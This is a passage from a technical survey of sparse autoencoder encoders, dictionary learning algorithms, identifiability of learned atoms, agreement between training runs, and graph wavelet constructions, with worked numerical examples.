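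A second test used clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. TopK reached an explained variance of 0.8 on a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better, using more atoms for clusters with more dimensions.

They then designed an encoder, SpaDE, to handle both cases. It measures the squared distance from the input to each of a set of learned points and converts the distances into nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1, many of them zero. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its best atoms matched the ten image classes more closely than the other three encoders' best atoms did.

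These results show that SAEs with different encoders aren't interchangeable. They are weaker evidence about which encoder to use on a language model, because each input in these clusters belongs to exactly one concept, whereas the superposition hypothesis treats an activation as a sum of several. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and warn that SpaDE's atoms can become too specialized.

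### The amortisation gap

All these encoders share a limitation called the amortisation gap, which is the loss from predicting a code with a fixed encoder instead of solving for the best code for each input. O'Neill and colleagues proved that no choice of W can remove this gap when the dictionary is overcomplete and codes can have two or more active atoms.

Their argument uses the rank of a matrix. If a ReLU encoder recovers every such code exactly, it must recover the m codes that have a single active atom with coefficient 1. Column i of the matrix WD holds the values that the encoder computes for atom i alone, before the nonlinearity, so WD must have ones on its diagonal and nothing positive elsewhere. When atoms i and j are both active with coefficient 1, the value for atom i is 1 plus atom j's contribution, because the map is linear. This value must also equal 1, so atom j's contribution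 must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so WD must be the m by m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W has only n columns, so the rank of WD is at most n, which is less than m.

Adding a constant b doesn't help, because the encoder must return the right value for coefficients of every size, which forces b to zero. TopK and JumpReLU also pass active coefficients on unchanged, so they fail for the same reason.

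The theorem shows only that an encoder can't recover every code exactly. An encoder can still come close on typical codes, as the encoder of Arpit and colleagues did when few atoms were active. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or steps. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the gap in experiments.

Their main synthetic data had 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active. They scored each method by the average correlation between true coefficients and the learned ones matched to them. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with one hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder. Optimizing each code separately, starting from the SAE's prediction, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding beat all the others by more than 10% on the codes. In a test with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and known codes,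 the hidden-layer encoder's advantage was slightly larger.

They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The first used a standard ReLU encoder, the second used an encoder with a hidden layer, and the third used an iterative method with 100 steps per batch. The hidden-layer encoder had a lower error than the standard one (0.055 against 0.061 of the input's squared size) with fewer active atoms (31 against 36). A language model then labeled 500 atoms from each method, and a second copy of the model used each label to predict which new examples would activate that atom. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two methods.

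This counters the worry that a more powerful encoder must produce less interpretable atoms. But it doesn't show that more accurate codes are easier to label, because the iterative method had no advantage over the standard encoder. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the iterative method poorly, and they don't explain the hidden-layer encoder's high score.

A fixed encoder may also depend on which concepts occurred together in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic data, leaving some combinations of active atoms out of the training set. With 100 atoms, ten of them active, a method that solved for each code separately could learn the dictionary from about 1,000 examples and handle the new combinations. SAEs did not match it, however many examples they were trained on.

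### Matching-pursuit SAEs

One way to reduce the gap is to build an iterative method into the SAE and train the dictionary through it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with matching pursuit, the simpler predecessor of OMP. Like OMP, its MP-SAE selects one atom at each of k steps. It then adds the atom's inner product with the residual to that atom's coefficient and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. MP-SAE uses the dictionary for both encoding and decoding, so it has no separate encoder matrix.

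Matching pursuit solves the earlier example in one step, because subtracting the diagonal atom leaves no residual. For the point (2, 1), it first selects the diagonal atom with a coefficient of 2.12, then the horizontal atom with 0.5. Because it does not refit the first coefficient, it reconstructs the point as (2, 1.5). OMP can select the same two atoms, but it would refit the coefficients to 1.41 and 1, which reconstructs the point exactly.

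In the paper's tests on four vision models, MP-SAEs explained more variance than one-pass SAEs with the same number of active atoms. On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAEs with ten active atoms kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-pass SAEs levelled off. The first atoms selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes.

MP-SAEs also learn dictionaries whose atoms overlap more than those of other SAEs, but the atoms active together on one input overlap less. This is because the encoder subtracts each selected atom's contribution, which leaves little for similar atoms to reconstruct. One-pass encoders do not subtract in this way, and Costa and colleagues argue that they therefore favour nearly perpendicular atoms, even if the concepts in the data are not nearly perpendicular.

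Users can also change an MP-SAE's active count after training, because no step of matching pursuit increases the error. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a TopK SAE's error fell until the count reached its training value of 100 and then rose sharply, while an MP-SAE's error kept falling.

MP-SAEs are slow because their k steps must run one after another and each compares the residual with every atom. More seriously, their better reconstructions may not come from better atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. MP-SAEs reconstructed these activations well by using accidental overlaps between crowded directions, without learning the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way.

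*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the opposite result on its own synthetic data, where only the MP-SAE correctly recovered a two-level tree of concepts. However, that tree had 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, so there was no crowding to exploit. The larger test is closer to what the superposition hypothesis predicts for a language model, so higher explained variance alone is weak evidence for MP-SAEs.

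### Better codes for an existing dictionary

Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a solver that finds each code separately can improve the codes, but it doesn't correct errors in the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this replacement using FISTA on synthetic data in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active atoms. When the data came from 3,072 atoms, a TopK SAE had learned them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. Replacing its encoder raised the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones from 0.86 to 0.95. With 9,216 atoms, the average similarity was only 0.23, and replacing the encoder left the correlation at 0.05, although explained variance rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43.

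Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that FISTA worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary, even with 10,000 atoms, but made no meaningful difference with an SAE's dictionary. They conclude that the SAE's dictionary limits performance.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) seems to contradict this. It replaced trained encoders with OMP on the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and attributes most of the shortfall of its compact dictionaries to the encoder. But it measured how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Better codes can improve that with any dictionary without making the atoms more accurate, as they improved explained variance in Choi and colleagues' second case. OMP was also much slower, processing 13,000 tokens per second against 1.8 million for the trained encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse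 autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites a similar result in BatchTopK SAEs, where extra ISTA steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well simple classifiers could detect concepts from the codes.

Solving for each code during training as well still has limits. Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated FISTA with dictionary updates, which worked well up to about 500 atoms. At 5,000, the learned atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B activations, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, classifiers using the method's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% for the raw activations.

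Still, the encoder may contribute to a bad dictionary. Each training step adjusts the atoms to suit the current codes, so Choi and colleagues suspect that errors in the codes cause separate training runs to learn different atoms.

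## Learning the atoms and knowing whether they are unique

If separate training runs on the same data learn different atoms, it is unclear what any one dictionary reveals about the data. Agreement between runs is easy to confuse with correctness, meaning that the atoms match the concepts the network uses. Several runs can learn the same wrong atoms, or each may find a different part of a larger set of concepts. Agreement is much easier to measure because it requires no knowledge of the true concepts.

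### Alternating between codes and atoms

Dictionary learning minimizes the same objective as before, squared error plus an L1 penalty, but over the atoms as well as the codes of a whole dataset. The joint problem is not convex. For example, swapping two atoms along with their coefficients gives an equally good solution, but a dictionary halfway between the two versions contains the same atom twice and usually fits worse. Chang, Tolooshams and Ba (2019), in *RandNet*, describe the classical way around this, which is to alternate between two easier problems:

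1. Hold the atoms fixed and solve for the code of each input. With an L1 penalty, this problem is convex.
2. Hold the codes fixed and choose the unit-length atoms that minimize the total squared error. Then return to step 1.

If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the codes are the columns of Z, the best atoms in step 2 are D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹, ignoring the length constraint. Olshausen and Field's procedure made a small adjustment to the atoms instead of solving for them exactly. Solving each step exactly never increases the objective, but the process can still settle on a poor dictionary, so the starting point matters.

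### K-SVD and gradient training

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced in 2006, updates one atom at a time and corrects that atom's coefficients in the same step. Each round begins by computing all the codes with a method such as OMP, allowing at most k active atoms per input. It then goes through the atoms in turn. For atom dᵢ:

1. Collect the inputs whose codes use dᵢ.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from these inputs. The remainders, placed side by side, form a matrix E.
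3. Compute the singular value decomposition of E. Its leading term is the best approximation of E that uses a single direction, with one coefficient per input.
4. Replace dᵢ with that direction and its old coefficients with the new ones.

Suppose two inputs use an atom lying along the horizontal axis, and their remainders are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The best coefficients for the current atom are 3 and 1, which leave a squared error of 2. K-SVD rotates the atom to 22.5 degrees and changes the coefficients to 3.15 and 1.31, reducing the error to 0.34. Inputs that didn't use the atom before the update still don't use it, so the codes stay sparse. If each code could contain only one active atom with a coefficient of 1, the alternation would reduce to k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points.

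In SAE training, the encoder predicts the codes for a batch of inputs instead of solving for them in a separate step, and a single gradient step then adjusts the encoder and decoder slightly. Each batch can be discarded after use. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on 512 million activations without repeating any. K-SVD revisits the whole dataset in every round, and Nelson and colleagues note that classical methods don't scale to the millions or billions of tokens that SAEs need. The SAE's speed comes with an amortisation gap, which K-SVD avoids. Neither method is certain to find the best dictionary.

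### When the data determine the atoms

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. No data can determine these three properties, because reordering the atoms, flipping their signs or rescaling them leaves every reconstruction the same if the coefficients are changed to match.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, give general conditions under which the data settle everything else. They assume that each input combines at most k of m atoms, plus a small error, and ask whether a different dictionary of the same size could fit the inputs equally well with k active atoms. It can't, apart from small differences, under these conditions:

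- Different codes with at most k active atoms always produce different inputs. This is the spark condition again, and almost every dictionary satisfies it if the inputs have at least 2k dimensions.
- The sets of active atoms are varied enough to isolate each atom, so that the sets containing a given atom have no other atom in common. Each atom also belongs to the same number of sets.
- Each of these sets occurs in more than (k − 1) × C(m, k) inputs, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. Any k of the codes on one set must be linearly independent.

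The proof is easiest to follow without noise. A rival dictionary has only C(m, k) sets of k atoms with which to encode all the inputs that use one particular set of k original atoms. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these inputs must share a rival set. Those k inputs span the k-dimensional subspace of the original set, so the rival set spans it too. This holds for every set in the collection. The subspaces of all the sets containing a given atom meet only in the line through that atom, so the rival dictionary must have an atom on the same line.

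With noise, the recovered atoms are off by at most a constant times the error in the fit, provided that error is small enough. No known method computes the constant efficiently in general, and checking the spark condition is NP-hard.

The conditions can be met with m(k − 1) × C(m, k) + m inputs, which is about two trillion for 64 atoms with eight active and about 10^501 for the Gemma SAE. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations with small collections of sets, the chance of success approached one with a small fraction of the inputs needed to guarantee it. The theorem requires far less variety than earlier results, which needed every possible combination of k atoms to occur. Under the theorem, m combinations can be enough, for example if the atoms are arranged in a circle and each combination consists of k neighbours.

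Choosing too large a dictionary weakens the guarantee. With 64 true atoms arranged in such a circle and eight active, the guarantee covers only 50 of the true atoms if a researcher assumes there are 66.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare dictionaries of different sizes in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a dictionary represents activations exactly with at most K active atoms per input, that it satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and that the codes on every set of K atoms are varied. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary with that property can represent the activations exactly using fewer than K active atoms on every input. If another such dictionary has fewer atoms in total, it must use at least 2K active atoms on some inputs to represent the activations exactly.

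If the data came from a sparse dictionary, theorems like these answer both questions, because two dictionaries that fit well enough must both match the true atoms. The theorems can't show that a network's activations came from a sparse dictionary.

### Learning from compressed measurements

Sometimes even the inputs are unavailable, and the learner has only the measurements y = Φx, where the matrix Φ has fewer rows than columns. Since x = Dz, the measurements are y = (ΦD)z, so they have the same sparse code z as the inputs, but with the dictionary ΦD. In *Adaptive Compressed Sensing*, Coulter, Hillar and colleagues (2009) proposed learning ΦD directly by applying ordinary sparse coding to the measurements. They wanted to explain how a brain area could interpret signals that reach it through a limited number of randomly wired fibres.

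They compressed image patches of 144 pixels to 60 measurements and learned 432 atoms. The resulting weights from pixels to coefficients looked noisy. But when they correlated each coefficient with the original patches, they found smooth patterns like those from sparse coding on the full images.

In *Deciphering subsampled data*, Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010) tested the method on patches with known codes. Each 256-pixel patch combined eight patterns from a standard set of cosine waves, and Φ reduced it to 128 measurements. The method activated exactly the right eight atoms for 95.4% of patches, and for all of them once small coefficients were removed. But the measurements alone can't determine D, because adding anything to D that Φ maps to zero leaves ΦD unchanged. Isely and colleagues needed 10,000 uncompressed patches to recover the original patterns with the least-squares formula given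 earlier. People who label an SAE's atoms also have to go back to the original inputs.

RandNet avoids this ambiguity because it is given Φ and uses many different versions of it. If one matrix maps a direction to zero, another usually does not. The encoder runs FISTA on the measurements, and training adjusts D itself. In a test with 500-dimensional inputs, 20 atoms and three active, RandNet learned the dictionary from as few as 50 random Gaussian measurements per input. This was an easy case because the dictionary was far from overcomplete and training started from a perturbed copy of the true atoms. On images of handwritten digits, Chang and colleagues started from random atoms and compressed the images to half their size. A classifier using the resulting codes had a 1.56% error rate, compared with about 1.05% for the best method they cite that used the full images.

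### Where SAE training can get stuck

The uniqueness theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data, but they don't show that SAE training will find one. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study the training loss in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their framework also covers transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from those of the layer before, and crosscoders, which jointly reconstruct activations from several layers or models. They assume that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular concept directions with nonnegative coefficients.

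Their main results are for extreme sparsity, where inputs with two or more active concepts are too rare to matter. The loss then separates into one term per concept, and a solution is optimal if and only if it perfectly reconstructs each concept when it is the only one active.

This condition is weaker than recovering the concepts. With a ReLU encoder and no sparsity penalty, 2n atoms along the positive and negative coordinate axes reconstruct every n-dimensional activation perfectly without identifying the concepts. With TopK and k = 1, however, the condition requires an atom along each concept's direction.

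Tang and colleagues also prove that training can get stuck at suboptimal solutions. Suppose that two equally common concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. A TopK encoder with k = 1 has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5), so it activates only the first atom for both concepts. The best direction for that atom is (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs both concepts as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 each. No small change to the weights reduces this error, and the second atom gets no gradient because it is never active. Such "dead" atoms are common in practice, and the result helps explain why reinitializing them during training works.

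### How often training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, first using the decoder vectors and then the encoder vectors. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

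Only 42% of the atoms were shared between SAEs trained on Pythia, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 atoms trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Chance would produce far less agreement, since two random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

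Agreement fell as the dictionary or the number of active atoms grew, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Shared atoms were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared ones also had good labels, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss atoms that people would find meaningful.

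To measure the stability of individual atoms, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 atoms. On average, an atom from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the matching criterion was looser, comparing only decoder vectors, and the model and dictionary size were different.

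The atoms in this average fell mostly into two groups. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller number reappeared in almost none. The unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links an atom's stability to how crowded its neighbourhood is.

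The unstable atoms changed from run to run, but they spanned a similar subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently, much as one can rotate the coordinates of a narrow code without changing its reconstructions. But the region's effective dimension was around 60% of the full space, so knowing the region still leaves much undetermined.

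They also made a more stable dictionary by pooling the atoms from several runs, removing duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Identifiable SAEs

Besides pooling runs or tying atoms to data points, researchers can try to remove the causes of disagreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. This definition doesn't require the atoms to match true concepts.

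It covers codes as well as atoms because, as the three atoms in the plane showed, a single dictionary can allow several exact codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that two encoders can then use different active atoms and reconstruct equally well. They blame three characteristics of SAEs for unstable results, and propose a remedy for each:

- **Nonnegative coefficients.** Most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, so their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. Such pairs use up capacity and have a coherence close to 1. The remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, including negative ones.
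- **Overlapping atoms.** Nothing in the usual training loss keeps atoms distinct enough for their codes to be unique. The remedy is a penalty on overlap among the 2k atoms that respond most strongly to each input. For each of these atoms, it adds up the squared inner products with the others, and then averages the totals.
- **A weak encoder.** A single pass can't compute good codes. The remedy is a LISTA-style encoder with five steps.

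The overlap penalty approximates a restricted isometry condition that applies only to sets of atoms that occur in the data. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes if both satisfy this condition, have varied enough codes and reconstruct almost every input well. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from GPT-6 Astra. While doing so, they found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak and replaced it.

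They tested the remedies cumulatively, training several SAEs of each type from different random starts. The synthetic data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active. The real data were activations from Pythia-160M, scaled to length one. The SAEs also had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active. In the table, atom similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, and code overlap is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

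| SAE | Synthetic: atom similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| All three remedies | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

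On the synthetic data, the three remedies together made the runs almost identical. Most of the improvement in the atoms came from AbsTopK, but the test favoured it because the true coefficients were negative as often as positive. The five-step encoder then corrected the codes. Running OMP on the AbsTopK dictionaries had already raised the code overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the atoms were good and the one-pass encoder was limiting the codes.

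On Pythia, every remedy involved a trade-off. AbsTopK increased the number of active atoms that two runs had in common from about 23 of 40 to about 31, but its reconstructions were slightly worse. The overlap penalty reduced the measured overlap from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.10 expected of random atoms, but the runs agreed less than with AbsTopK alone. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but the worst agreement between runs. On the image model DINOv2, no version beat TopK on both reconstruction and code overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimization. The theorem offers limited reassurance here because it is most informative when the error is close to zero, and the SAEs on Pythia left about 15% to 18% of the squared length unexplained.

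Choi and colleagues had more success with a better way of computing codes. Their method, ConSDL, drops the linear encoder and solves for each input's code during training. In 16 synthetic settings, it recovered the atoms and codes almost perfectly. Across four sets of vision and language activations, its agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for atoms and 35.9% higher for coefficients than the average for six types of SAE. This suggests that Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder failed because it was hard to train, and that more accurate codes can help.

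### Agreement and the network's concepts

Greater agreement between runs doesn't necessarily bring the atoms closer to the network's concepts. For example, the small networks of Elhage and colleagues stored pairs of separate concepts in opposite directions. An AbsTopK SAE could represent such a pair with a single atom, positive for one concept and negative for the other. Every run might find that atom, but it would be polysemantic. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the more stable SAEs didn't detect known concepts any better than the others. Classifiers using the SAEs' codes on Pythia had accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9% for all four types of SAE, with ordinary TopK the highest.

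Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, use one score to compare the atoms of two runs and another to compare learned atoms with the true ones, which is possible only when the true ones are known. Comparison with the true atoms can reveal errors that repeated runs would share. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), for instance, when two concepts tended to occur together, the SAE mixed part of one concept's direction into the other's atom. A new random start would not remove this error, because its cause was in the data.

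For real networks, Gerasimov and colleagues provide indirect evidence that stable atoms matter more than unstable ones. When they replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out some atoms, removing stable atoms harmed next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The model's predictions therefore depend on the information the stable atoms carry, although the model might not use each atom as a separate unit.

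Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested whether SAEs learn the same atoms when the dictionary size changes, which is a larger change than a new random start. Their theory predicts that a dictionary too small for all the concepts will still recover the most common ones, as long as no two concepts always occur together and the fit is close to the best possible. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. This is much better than the theory guarantees. If the frequency of concepts falls with the square of their rank, for example, the number of concepts guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size.

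They also compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, and found that between 26% and 59% of atoms matched. For principal components, the median was 1% and the highest was 15%. An atom that reflected an accidental correlation in one collection would be unlikely to reappear in another, so agreement across collections is better evidence of real structure than agreement between runs on the same data. But it can't rule out errors caused by correlations common to all the collections, or by the design of the SAE.

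## Graph wavelets as local atoms

Atoms that are fixed in advance rather than learned can't differ between training runs. Engineers have long used fixed atoms called wavelets for sound and images. Each wavelet describes a change at one place and one scale, so its meaning is known before anyone looks at the data, for example "the values here differ from the values slightly further away". This local pattern may or may not match a concept. Graph wavelets extend the idea to data with an irregular layout, such as measurements at road junctions or weather stations.

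### Graph signals and the Laplacian

A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges, and each edge has a positive weight that indicates the strength of the connection. A graph signal assigns one number to each node. *Wavelets on Graphs via Spectral Graph Theory* (Hammond, Vandergheynst and Gribonval, 2009) gives the example of infection rates in cities, with the transport links between them as edges. A signal f on n nodes is a vector of n numbers, so it can be sparsely coded like any other vector.

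The graph Laplacian is a matrix L that compares each node with its neighbours. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, then

(Lf)(i) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j)).

Multiplying by f again gives fᵀLf, the sum of wᵢⱼ(f(i) − f(j))² over all edges, which is small when connected nodes have similar values. In a row of eight nodes with a weight of 1 on each of the seven edges, the signal 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 changes across only one edge, so fᵀLf is 16. The alternating signal 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 changes across all seven, so fᵀLf is 112.

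The n eigenvectors of L are a natural first choice of atoms. They are perpendicular to each other and act like sine waves for the graph. The eigenvalue λ of a unit-length eigenvector χ equals χᵀLχ, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly from node to node and those with large eigenvalues vary quickly. On a connected graph, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and its eigenvector is constant. A signal's graph Fourier transform is the set of its inner products with the eigenvectors.

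These atoms are usually not local. The equation Lχ = λχ relates the value at each node to the values at its neighbours, so if χ is zero at a node and at all but one of its neighbours, it must be zero at the last neighbour too. In a row of nodes, two adjacent zeros therefore make the whole vector zero, so no eigenvector can be confined to part of the row. Other graphs have exceptions. If two dead-end roads meet at the same junction, for example, one eigenvector can be 1 at the first dead end, −1 at the second and zero everywhere else. But *Graph Neural Networks With Lifting-based Adaptive Graph Wavelets* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes graph Fourier atoms in general as dense and spread over the whole graph. Representing a signal that changes in only one place therefore tends to require many of them.

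### Spectral graph wavelets

On a line, one can make a whole family of wavelets by moving and stretching a single small wave. It is unclear what stretching would mean on an irregular graph. Hammond and colleagues solve this by stretching along the eigenvalues instead. They choose a function g that is zero at 0, rises, and then falls back towards zero. To make the wavelet at node i with scale t:

1. Start with a spike, a signal that is 1 at node i and 0 elsewhere.
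2. Take its inner product with each eigenvector.
3. Multiply each result by g(tλ), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue.
4. Add up the eigenvectors, using these numbers as coefficients.

In matrix form, the wavelet is g(tL) applied to the spike. A small t gives more weight to eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which produces a narrow wavelet with rapid changes, and a large t produces a broad one.

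The atom at node i can be local even though it is built from eigenvectors that cover the whole graph, because the eigenvectors nearly cancel away from node i. If g(x) is close to x for small x, then g(tL) is close to tL at fine scales, and applying L to a spike at node 4 of the row gives (0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0). Each further multiplication by L reaches one edge further. Hammond and colleagues prove that if g(x) behaves like x^K near zero, the wavelet's value at any node more than K edges from i, relative to the wavelet's length, shrinks to zero at least as fast as t does. This guarantee holds only at fine scales, and a coarse wavelet may cover much of the graph.

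The wavelets can't represent a signal's average because g(0) = 0, so Hammond and colleagues add a set of smooth atoms, one per node. With four scales, the dictionary has five atoms per node, so it is overcomplete, and finding a sparse code requires a method such as OMP. Computing all the eigenvectors was infeasible for graphs of more than a few thousand nodes, so Hammond and colleagues approximate g by a polynomial, which requires only repeated multiplication by L. *Long-Range Graph Wavelet Networks* (2025) still describes calculating all the eigenvectors as impractical on large graphs.

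### Diffusion wavelets

A second construction avoids eigenvectors altogether by using a random walk. Gao, Wolf and Hirn (2018), in *Geometric Scattering for Graph Data Analysis*, consider a walker who stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to the edge weights. The matrix P holds the probabilities for one step, so column i of P^t shows where a walker who started at node i is likely to be after t steps. The wavelets at scale j are the columns of

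P^(2^(j−1)) − P^(2^j).

Each wavelet is the walker's distribution after 2^(j−1) steps minus its distribution after 2^j steps. At the first scale, a walker that starts at node 4 of the row is at nodes 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after one step. After two steps, the probabilities at nodes 2 to 6 are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The difference is (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, −1, 0, 0)/16, a small bump with a dip on either side.

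Such a wavelet sums to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. It is also exactly zero more than 2^j edges from its starting node, since the walker can't get there in time. The reach doubles at each scale, so ten scales extend to 1,024 edges. Gao and colleagues explain that, when applied to a signal, the matrix for scale j responds to sharp changes or oscillations within 2^j steps of a node, whereas P^(2^j) itself only averages. No information is lost if one also keeps the finest and coarsest parts, because

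(I − P) + (P − P²) + (P² − P⁴) + … + P^(2^J) = I,

where I is the identity matrix and J is the number of scales.

These atoms overlap, as the spectral ones do. *Diffusion Scattering Transforms on Graphs* (2018) notes that this form of the transform does not preserve a signal's squared size. Coifman and Maggioni's original diffusion wavelets of 2006 used the same doubling of powers but made all the atoms perpendicular. *Orthogonal Transforms for Signals on Directed Graphs* (2021) explains that high powers shrink most eigenvalues almost to zero, so a few atoms are enough to cover the few directions that remain at coarse scales. A graph with n nodes has n atoms in total, with a coherence of 0, and every signal has exactly one exact code. According to Hammond and colleagues, making the atoms perpendicular complicates the construction and makes it harder to see how an atom relates to the random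 walk.

### Haar wavelets on eight nodes

Haar wavelets are the simplest orthogonal wavelets, and they show why local atoms can give sparse codes. To build them on the row of eight nodes, we split the row in half, split each half again, and continue down to single nodes. Each split gives one atom, which is constant and positive on one side, equally negative on the other, and zero everywhere else. These seven atoms and a constant atom make eight, each with unit norm.

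| Haar atom | Coefficient for 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Coefficient for 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant on all eight nodes | 8.49 | 9.90 |
| Nodes 1–4 against 5–8 | −5.66 | −4.24 |
| Nodes 1–2 against 3–4 | 0 | −2 |
| Nodes 5–6 against 7–8 | 0 | 0 |
| Node 3 against 4 | 0 | −2.83 |
| Node 1 against 2, 5 against 6, 7 against 8 | 0 | 0 |

A wavelet has a nonzero coefficient only when the signal's averages on its two sides differ. In the first signal, the jump falls at the first split, so every smaller region is constant and the code has two nonzero coefficients. In the second, the jump is between nodes 3 and 4. It falls inside one region at each of the three levels, so the code has four nonzero coefficients, three for wavelets and one for the constant atom.

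A single jump can activate at most one wavelet per level, so a signal with one jump on a row of 1,024 nodes needs at most 11 coefficients. Laplacian eigenvectors need more coefficients than wavelets for both short signals, with five for the first and all eight for the second.

Both signals have fᵀLf = 16, so the Laplacian's measure of smoothness doesn't determine how sparse the code is. The sparsity depends on where the jump falls relative to the splits. If the first split came after node 3 instead of node 4, the second signal would need only two coefficients.

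One can build similar atoms on an arbitrary graph by repeatedly dividing its nodes into smaller connected regions. *Generalized Tree-Based Wavelet Transform* (2010) notes that this gives essentially the standard Haar wavelets when the divisions form a full binary tree. *Signal Representations on Graphs* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2015) shows that such atoms promote sparse codes for signals that are constant on a few regions. But the choice of regions can matter a great deal. In an example from *Graph Wavelets via Sparse Cuts* (2016), one division of a graph gives a sparse code for a signal, while another leaves a 22% error when only the top coefficients are kept.

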